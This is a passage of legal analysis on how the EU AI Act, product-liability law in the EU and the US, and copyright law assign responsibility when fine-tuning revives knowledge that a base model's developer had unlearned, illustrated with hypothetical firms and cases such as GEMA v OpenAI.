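The *provider of a general-purpose AI model* develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform many different tasks. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the model was trained using more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The *provider of an AI system* builds a product around a model and puts it on the market or into use. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

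If the furniture retailer fine-tunes Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to draft replies to customers, Meta is the provider of the model. The retailer is probably both the provider of the system, because it built the tool, and its deployer, because its staff use it.

A model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build systems on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

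Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties, but a model doesn't qualify just because anyone can download its weights. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, and the Commission lists this kind of limit as disqualifying. So Meta probably has to provide the documentation.

### The one-third test

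The Act states that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes its provider. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts the approximation

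$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $P$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. If the fine-tuner trains all the weights of the same model, $6P$ appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The test is then whether the fine-tuner trained on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

We assume that Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights and that Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. We also assume that the retailer trains all the weights on 10,000 customer letters averaging 430 tokens each, or 4.3 million tokens in total.

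| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| One third of it | 5 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| The retailer's letters, read once | 4.3 million | $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ |
| The retailer's letters, read 100 times | 430 million | $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ |

One training pass through the letters takes less than a millionth of the operations needed to reach the threshold. LoRA would need somewhat fewer, because it skips part of the calculation for the frozen weights. Unlearning runs use datasets of a similar size or smaller, so they also fall far below the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning and unlearning therefore leave the duties for the model with the original developer.

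A fine-tuner who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the base model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the base model poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. For a model of Llama's size, even the lower threshold corresponds to training on about 700 billion tokens.

The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet its test and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The word "indicative" also leaves room for exceptions. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the test more firmly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

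A company that takes on the developer's duties has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. It would not have to account for anything in the developer's corpus. But if the base model has systemic risk, the company must assess and reduce the risks of the modified model, some of which will come from inherited capabilities.

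A company can also become the provider of a whole model without training it. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU market. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. The Commission does not limit the customer's duties to a modification, so the customer might have to summarise training data it has never seen.

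The duties also depend on who carries out the unlearning. If the developer does it, the Commission considers the result the same model, and the developer must update the documentation. Nobody has to update anything under the rules for models if an independent fine-tuner runs the same procedure below the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning through a developer's online service is less clear, because the developer keeps control of the weights, which the Commission considers an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

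### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, such as Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which does this work within the Commission, sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

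The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, left the four basic duties unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and rewrote parts of Article 25, which governs how responsibility moves between companies. It also added a ban that applies to inherited abilities more directly than any of the rules for models.

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not place on the market an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or user features make such output foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban has no computing threshold and applies whether the ability came from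 the base model or from fine-tuning.

The greeting-card company's fine-tuning brought back an actress's face that the developer had erased. If customers could also easily obtain sexual images of her, the company, as the provider of the system, would need its own safeguards. The European Parliament and Council expect safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. An erasure that the developer tested only before the fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the company met this standard. Suppression can be enough, because the examples of acceptable measures include output controls as well as data cleaning. The ban applies to a deployer only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output doesn't count.

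It is unclear how much a user has to change the model before the provider is no longer responsible. The ban concerns output that is possible "without requiring significant technical modification". A user who revives an erased concept with a few minutes of LoRA training has made a technical modification, but regulators and courts will have to decide whether it is significant.

### What the developer must tell the fine-tuner

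A developer must give system builders the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own obligations. An annex to the Act also requires information on the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to curate it. It seems reasonable to read these requirements as covering residual knowledge at a general level, because filtering a subject out of the corpus is a form of curation, and an erasure that fails after a little harmless fine-tuning is a limitation.

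But the Act doesn't mention residual knowledge, and a developer that never tested for it could claim to have had nothing to report. The developer also doesn't have to list the facts or people its model knows. The retailer could learn from good documentation that the corpus included news sites and that the developer had removed hazardous biology, but not whether the corpus included a particular page about a private person.

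The European Commission mentions unlearning only once in its guidelines, in an exemption for developers who released a model before 2 August 2025. They need not retrain the model or make it unlearn anything where this is impossible for actions already taken, where some information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption is weak evidence that newer models must unlearn things on request, since none of the four basic duties requires developers to remove knowledge.

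A company that builds a system on a model can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken these rules. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the Commission has opened a special channel for such complaints, including those about inadequate technical documentation. The retailer's own system would usually fall to a national authority, because the retailer didn't develop the underlying model. National authorities are less ready than the AI Office. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, which were due the previous August.

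### How a change of purpose moves responsibility

A company can take on much heavier duties by changing what a system is for, even if it changes no weights. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including the selection of job applicants. According to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an unofficial copy of the provision before the 2026 amendment, a deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

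A recruitment agency that buys a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it had built the ranking tool itself on a bare model, it would have been the provider from the start. In both cases, the developer of the underlying model keeps the model duties, but the agency must manage the risks of the whole system. If the base model links an applicant's name to an old newspaper report about a trial, and this lowers her ranking, the agency must address the problem, even though it didn't supply the report and may be unable to delete it from the weights.

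The provider's description of a system's purpose therefore matters a great deal. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, the Commission wants providers to state a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. The rules for uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

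Unlearning could itself shift responsibility to the company that performs it. A company that buys a high-risk system and makes it unlearn a person's details may also damage knowledge the system needs, as happened in many of the experiments. That could amount to a substantial modification and make the company the new provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank with industry supporters, notes that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies.

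The 2026 amendment gives the new provider stronger rights to information. If the new provider turned someone else's finished system into a high-risk one, the first provider must supply documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and allow targeted technical access for testing. An erasure that the first provider knows to be reversible would fit that description. But the first provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, and it has little reason to look for failures because it only has to disclose "known" ones.

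A developer that supplied only a model comes under a different paragraph of the Act. The developer and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The Act exempts free and open-source tools and components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models, and makes breaches of either paragraph punishable by fines. These rules should help a recruitment agency negotiating with a developer. It is harder to see how they would work for an open model that thousands of companies have downloaded without contacting the developer.

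### Should fine-tuners have duties of their own?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes three options for legislators. They can regulate the companies that modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or make no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. The paper was written before the Commission published its one-third test.

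The case for regulating fine-tuners is that they can undo a developer's precautions, on purpose or by accident, and rules that apply only to developers achieve little when that happens. Developers also can't predict every modification, while a fine-tuner at least knows what it changed, and a regulator could deal with the fine-tuner directly. But fine-tuners are numerous and varied, and many are small companies that would find compliance expensive. They may also lack the information or access to find the risks in a model they didn't build.

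The unlearning experiments make that last objection much stronger against a duty to delete inherited knowledge than against a duty to test the model. A fine-tuner can't be sure of deleting the knowledge or prove that it has, but it can easily test its own model after fine-tuning.

Developers are fewer than fine-tuners and usually have more money, and only they can filter the pretraining data. Williams and colleagues warn that strict duties could make developers too restrictive about what others may do with their models. A regulator might also have no way to intervene when a developer's precautions fail. Guidance and liability law would keep regulation narrow, but may not be enough to control the risks.

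They recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance now and include modification risks in any rules for developers. Governments should also monitor what fine-tuners do and be ready to regulate those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Such a fine-tuner might have to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. This seems sensible, though the evidence on relearning already supports one modest duty for anyone who fine-tunes a model for release. If the developer has declared that it removed something and published its test, the fine-tuner could repeat that test afterwards.

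### Computing power as the measure

The European Commission chose computing power as the measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily, even before training begins. Setting the threshold relative to the original model also avoids penalising people who modify large models, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. The Commission expects, plausibly, that a modification above the threshold will change the model significantly.

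The compute threshold has a weakness: when fine-tuning only has to undo a suppression, the amount of training is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. Twenty training steps began to restore erased celebrities in an image generator, and fine-tuning on school mathematics brought back hazardous biology knowledge in a language model. Even the long, deliberate attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times less compute than the threshold.

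The Commission partly justifies its threshold by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change systemic risk. A developer can foresee that a little fine-tuning may revive erased knowledge, so leaving the model duties with the developer in that case is defensible. It is harder to defend when a fine-tuner uses a small dataset to teach the model something dangerous that the developer had kept out.

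The documentation can also fail to show that an erased subject has returned. A company might fine-tune a model below the threshold, unintentionally restore the subject, and upload the result for others to use. The next company would have only the original developer's documentation, which describes the model before it was fine-tuned.

Regulators could instead ask whether the model's capabilities have changed. This is closer to what matters, but a company wouldn't know whether the rules applied until after training, and every fine-tuner would have to run tests even though most would be exempt. Regulators could also keep the computing-power threshold for the full set of duties but require fine-tuners to repeat a published erasure test above a much lower threshold, or regardless of how much computing power they used. The Commission has kept the option to change its approach as technology and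 the market develop, and can do so without amending the Act because the one-third test appears only in its guidelines.

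## Who pays when inherited knowledge causes injury

Suppose a small company sells an app that gives advice on household cleaning. It built the app on an open base model, which a large technology firm had released for free, and fine-tuned the model on product guides. In early tests the model sometimes recommended removing limescale with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off toxic chlorine gas. The base model had picked up the tip from web forums. The company unlearned the tip with NPO, checked 300 answers about limescale, found nothing dangerous and launched the app in January 2027. In March it fine-tuned the model again on harmless conversations about laundry and didn't repeat the test. The model began recommending the mixture again, and a customer who followed the advice damaged her lungs.

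The injured person can sue the app company, the base-model developer or both. If she lives in the European Union, she may not have to show that either was careless, but in the United States much of the case could depend on showing it.

### Advice from a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. The customer has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Fault doesn't come into it. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had "after 9 December", and the old rules covered only products from before that date, so a product first sold on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither. The European Union corrected this in May 2026.)

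Software is now a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) expressly include AI systems. But they exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and the app company could argue that a bad cleaning tip is only information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

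An app differs from a newspaper because the software itself produces the advice. Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of behaving unexpectedly is liable for its harmful behaviour. This seems the better way to read the Directive for a chatbot, though courts will have to decide.

If the app counts as a product, it is probably defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its presentation and foreseeable use. People who ask a cleaning app about limescale don't expect advice that produces poison gas. A general warning that answers may contain mistakes wouldn't cure the defect.

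The Directive covers only certain types of damage. The customer can claim for her injury, including medical costs and lost income, and for any medically recognised psychological harm. She can also claim for damage to her own property, unless she uses it only for work, and for the loss of private data. National law decides whether she gets anything for pain and suffering. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim under the Directive, so claims over personal data in the weights need a different legal basis.

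### The base model as a component

The app company develops the app and sells it under its own name, which makes it the manufacturer. Its liability covers defects in any component it built into the app. A component can be intangible, so a base model appears to qualify, although the European Union names only AI system providers, not model providers, as examples of software manufacturers. The base model's developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the app defective. Both are then jointly and severally liable, so the customer can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves.

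The developer has several possible defences. If it released the model before 9 December 2026, it could argue that the old rules, which didn't mention software, still govern its part. It could also deny that the model was defective, since a model needs the information that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine to warn people against mixing them. A tendency to recommend the mixture is harder to defend, but the public may expect less safety from a general-purpose model than from a finished cleaning assistant. Under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the existence of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't make every unfiltered base model defective.

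A component maker is also not liable if it proves that the finished product's design caused the defect in that product. This may be the developer's best argument, because the app company chose a general model for advice about chemicals, relied on unlearning, and added no filter to stop answers that combine bleach with an acid. The customer would reply that the dangerous tip was already in the model when the developer released it, and that the app's design only failed to catch it.

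Read literally, the Directive could make the developer liable for defects that strangers introduce into its openly licensed model. Under the Directive, a manufacturer controls its product when it can supply updates or when it "authorises or consents to" a modification by someone else. An open licence authorises modification in writing. If a defect results from a software update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after release.

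That would be a harsh result for a developer that has never heard of the app company. The recitals rule out inferring consent merely because a manufacturer made it technically possible to add a component, and a court might treat a general licence the same way. But the developer can't be certain of that, because a licence is an explicit permission. Its position would be worse if the app ran on its own servers, because the developer could then update the model at any time. Once a company has downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't install it on the company's systems.

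### Free models

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university had released the base model with no business purpose, it would normally owe the customer nothing under these rules. The app company would still be liable for the model as part of its app. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's new law contains the same exception.

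A model that is free to download can still count as commercial, since the European Union treats goods that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. The same would probably apply to a model that a technology firm releases to attract customers to its cloud services. The licence also matters, because the recitals describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. A licence that excludes the largest companies, as Llama 3.1's does, fits that description badly.

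The exemption leaves a fine-tuner who uses a university's model with no solvent developer to share the cost of compensation, even though such a model may come with better documentation and a public training corpus, which make its contents easier to check.

### Defences based on unlearning

The app company can't rely on the argument that the app was safe at launch and became defective only in March, because its own update revived the tip.

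The app company is liable as the manufacturer of its own app, even if it never touched the part of the model where the tip was stored. The Directive has a defence for companies whose modification didn't affect the defective part, and LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. But the defence protects only a company that is liable because it substantially modified someone else's product. Fine-tuning may not count as a substantial modification, because developers release open models expecting people to fine-tune them. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee it and it alters or increases the hazard. The app company's liability as a manufacturer doesn't depend on the AI Act's computing threshold for modified models.

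The state-of-the-art defence protects a manufacturer that proves scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if a small company didn't have it. The defence would probably fail here, because researchers had known since 2024 that later training could bring back unlearned facts, and anyone could have discovered the returned tip in March by asking about limescale again.

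The defence also concerns whether anyone could discover a defect, not whether anyone could repair it. The app company is still liable for selling an app that contains a fact even if no available method can reliably delete that fact from the base model. So the defence is nearly useless for residual knowledge that researchers already know how to look for, though it may still work for a harmful association that no test of the time would have revealed.

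Countries can also remove this defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

### Proving where the advice came from

The customer has no access to the training records. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose what is relevant, within limits that protect trade secrets. She might ask the app company for its forget set, its test questions and the model versions from before and after March, and ask the developer which documents it filtered out.

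Experts could then run a small relearning experiment for the court by asking the base model, the January version and the March version the same limescale questions. If the base model and the March version give the tip, the January version doesn't, and the tip never appears in the laundry conversations, then it must have come from knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. The company has good reason to keep its old versions, because the experiment can't be run without them.

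If a defendant withholds evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the customer shows that they are likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove them. The European Union gives having to explain how an AI system works internally as an example of such a difficulty, and the customer doesn't have to give that explanation to show that the difficulty exists. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

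These rules help her more against the app company than against the developer. A dangerous answer on her phone is strong evidence that the app was defective, but she would still have to show that the base model was probably defective too.

### National laws and the withdrawn directive

The EU's member states had until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, and the new rules apply there from 9 December, as Nicolas reports. Austria's government still hadn't sent parliament a bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

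A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country without a new law, the customer would have to rely on the old national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Laws may also differ among the countries that are on time. Finland and Sweden propose easier conditions for presuming a defect, but Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this.

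Each country's own law still governs negligence claims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the directive. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendment to the AI Act, replied that the Act is already a full rulebook.

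The withdrawal changes little for this customer, because she was physically injured and can use the no-fault rules. It matters more to people whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, since the AI Act provides no compensation.

### Negligence and the missing second test

If the customer lives in California, she can sue for negligence. She must show that a defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused her injury. Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

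$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate this exactly, but the reasoning is easy to apply to the app.

Suppose customers ask the app 50,000 questions about limescale a year, and after the March update 2% of the answers, or 1,000, contain the dangerous tip. If one in 200 of those leads to an injury, and an injury costs $20,000 on average, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. With a 2% failure rate, the chance that repeating the 300-answer test would have found at least one dangerous answer is $1 - 0.98^{300}$, or about 99.8%. Failing to repeat it looks plainly careless, since it might cost only $1,000 in staff time.

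The case would be harder if the company had never updated the model and the tip had survived at a low rate from the start. At one dangerous answer in 1,000, a test of 300 answers finds nothing about 74% of the time. A clean result therefore leaves a lot of room for danger. If a test of $n$ answers finds no failures, the highest failure rate that still fits the result, with 95% confidence, is about $3/n$:

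| Answers tested, none dangerous | Failure rate could still be | Dangerous answers per 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Even these limits hold only if the test questions are a fair sample of what customers ask and the test generates answers the same way the app does. A company that reuses the wording of its forget set tests the sentences that unlearning suppressed best. It might also never test a photograph of a stained kettle, even though a picture was enough to elicit Taylor Swift's birthplace.

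Passing a test is therefore evidence that the company took some care, and how much depends on the test. The evidence would be stronger if the company had used varied questions, asked each one several times, and checked whether a little harmless fine-tuning brought the tip back.

Unlearned facts can return, so an app maker may be careless to rely on unlearning alone when a simple output filter could block advice based on them. Under American law, following common industry practice is not conclusive proof of reasonable care, so it wouldn't be enough for the app maker to show that others test no more thoroughly.

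The developer could have foreseen in general terms that a model trained on web forums would repeat dangerous household tips. To prove negligence, the customer would also have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Filtering out every page that mentions mixing bleach and vinegar would remove the warnings along with the bad advice. It would have been easier to train the released model to decline requests for such advice, or to warn fine-tuners that unlearning is unreliable.

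### Component makers in American product liability

American product liability is mostly state law, and it usually distinguishes between a faulty individual item, an unsafe design and an inadequate warning. A claim about the app would concern its design or its warnings. In many states the customer would have to point to a reasonable alternative design, and an output filter is an obvious one. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

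Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier isn't liable just because someone else built its part into a dangerous product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes the supplier liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the design and the integration made the product defective. The usual reason for limiting liability is that the maker of a general-purpose part, such as a valve or a sheet of steel, can't be expected to inspect every machine that others build with it.

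A developer that only published its weights took no part in designing the cleaning app, so the customer would have to show that the model itself was defective. The comparison with steel is limited here, because steel becomes dangerous when someone designs a bad bridge, whereas the base model would have recommended the same mixture before the app company touched it. On the other hand, people use base models for many purposes, including chemistry teaching and crime fiction, and the app company knew about this tip when it chose to go ahead.

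An early court ruling deals with a similar relationship. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

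Google's alleged involvement makes that case different from one in which a stranger downloads a model. The judge decided only whether the claims could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. Still, the ruling suggests that an American court might distinguish between the two companies' liability by considering what the model supplier did to shape the product, as well as what it supplied.

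### What California forbids defendants to argue

California bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). This wording covers the base-model developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316 and has applied since 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025).

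The app company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the model revived the tip on its own. It may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For instance, it could try to show that the developer knew unlearned material returned easily in this model and didn't disclose this. The developer could reply that the app company retrained the model without testing it.

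The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and the customer still has to prove her negligence or product claim. It forbids the argument that the model did this by itself, but it permits the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen that laundry conversations would bring this back. The published experiments on relearning are the best evidence against the second argument.

The division of fault affects how much each company pays. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If the app company went bankrupt, the customer could lose that company's share of the compensation for pain and suffering, even after winning against both companies.

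### A federal bill that could favour the fine-tuner

Senators Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

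Fine-tuning an open model may not count as a substantial modification under the bill text that the Senate Judiciary Committee published. The definition depends partly on whether the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated the change, and the developer of an open model does both. If the app company therefore counts only as a deployer, it might avoid liability. The bill requires a court to dismiss a deployer that isn't otherwise liable if the court can hold a solvent developer to account.

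The app company may still be liable, because the bill also defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product. If the relevant product is the app, the company is a developer because it designed the app, but if the product is the model, the model's original developer could bear the whole loss. The bill's categories fit a business that uses a finished system better than they fit one that builds a new system from someone else's weights.

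Durbin and Hawley would also hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and let the deployer recover the money from the developer. This protects customers, but the deployer would recover little from a bankrupt developer.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, where it has been since September 2025, and PolicyRisk lists two more cosponsors who joined in March 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, doesn't list it among enacted laws. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

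### Licence terms and the final bill

A contract can change who ultimately pays, though it can't reduce what the injured customer may claim under the EU Directive. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 supplies the model "as is", excludes most of Meta's liability and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of it. If the base-model developer in the example had used the same terms, it could pay the customer and then recover the money from the app company. If the app company paid first, the exclusion would make it hard to recover any of the money from the developer.

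National law decides whether such terms are valid between the two companies. The Directive gives special protection only to very small and small software makers. A company that builds their software into its product may agree in advance not to claim from them, and the law must respect that agreement. This could help a start-up that supplies a fine-tuned model to a large manufacturer, but it doesn't help a start-up that builds on a large developer's model.

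The app company also could not negotiate, because it accepted the licence by downloading the weights. Durbin and Hawley's bill would make terms between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if the terms unreasonably limit liability, which might cover an indemnity of this kind. The European Directive has no equivalent rule.

Companies have more freedom to decide who bears losses that the Directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

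Contracts could also provide for disclosure, which would be more useful than just shifting the cost. A developer that sells access to its model could promise to disclose which erasures it has tested and how well they held up after fine-tuning, and to accept part of the loss if that information proves wrong. Reed Smith advises companies to make sure their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim. For a fine-tuner, that would include the developer's tests for residual knowledge.

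### Should the base-model developer carry more?

The main reason to place more of the loss on developers is that only they can keep a subject out of pretraining. A flaw in a popular base model can also reach thousands of apps, so a precaution may be worth its cost even if it costs more than the injuries from any one app. Developers can usually insure themselves more easily, while a small fine-tuner may go bankrupt after one serious claim. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and sees no reason to treat AI differently.

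However, the toy maker knows that children will play with the car, whereas the developer of a base model doesn't know whether the model will end up in a cleaning app or a chemistry course. A developer that gives away its weights earns nothing from each use that could pay for insurance. It might respond to heavier liability by keeping the weights private, which would also end much of the independent research on whether unlearning works. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and a second bill from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy. If developers always paid, fine-tuners would also have less reason to test their own products.

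Legal economists often suggest placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the cleaning tip, that was the app company. It knew its customers would ask about limescale, had already found the dangerous answer, and could have detected its return for about $1,000. The base model's developer is better placed to prevent harm from detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. A fine-tuner can't reliably delete that knowledge, an output filter is useless once someone has downloaded the weights, and few customers would miss the knowledge if the developer had filtered it out of the training data.

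Liability should also depend on what the developer told the fine-tuner. If the developer had advertised the tip as erased without checking whether the erasure survived fine-tuning, it should bear most of the loss, because it could have run the check once, before thousands of companies downloaded the model.

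## Copyright and personal data carried in model weights

Under copyright and data protection law, a model's weights may themselves be unlawful, even if the model never outputs the protected material. A dangerous cleaning tip, by contrast, injures nobody unless the model gives it. If the weights contain a copy of a song, or personal data that the developer had no right to use, a company may break the law just by holding or running the model. Anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, so liability could extend to them too.

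The difference between suppression and deletion has legal consequences for a fine-tuner who relies on unlearning. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on what a model's weights contain and reached opposite conclusions.

### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions as simple as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a title. Without web search, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave recognisable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. Both sides agreed the lyrics had been in the training data.

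In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich Regional Court treats the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work from which people can perceive it, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The court replied that it doesn't matter how memorisation works, or whether anyone can point to a separate record of each song. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that spreads a picture's information through the file.

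The court accepted ordinary outputs as proof, because chance is not a plausible explanation when a simple prompt returns a long enough stretch of a text that was in the training data. OpenAI tried to show that users can provoke a model into producing almost anything. It gave the model a riddle whose 13 one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The clues included another word for "without breath" and the result of six times six. The court thought this helped GEMA, because a prompt with so many instructions is nothing like a request for a song by its title.

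The court held that four lines of "Männer", 15 words in all, and the 25-word refrain of "36 Grad" were each protected on their own. The invented text around them did not change this. Unlearning that removed most of a song but left the refrain would therefore leave an infringement.

LG München I also considered that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, though it cites a legal commentary that disagrees. If other courts follow this view, a suppressed song remains a copy as long as someone with the weights can recover it. However, the recovery experiments mostly concerned facts, and a model might lose a song's exact wording more easily than it loses facts.

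OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyse them unless the owners have opted out. The court accepted that this covers copies made while assembling a dataset, but held that it doesn't cover copies that stay in the finished model, because they serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works.

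### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its two main copyright claims. It had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures.

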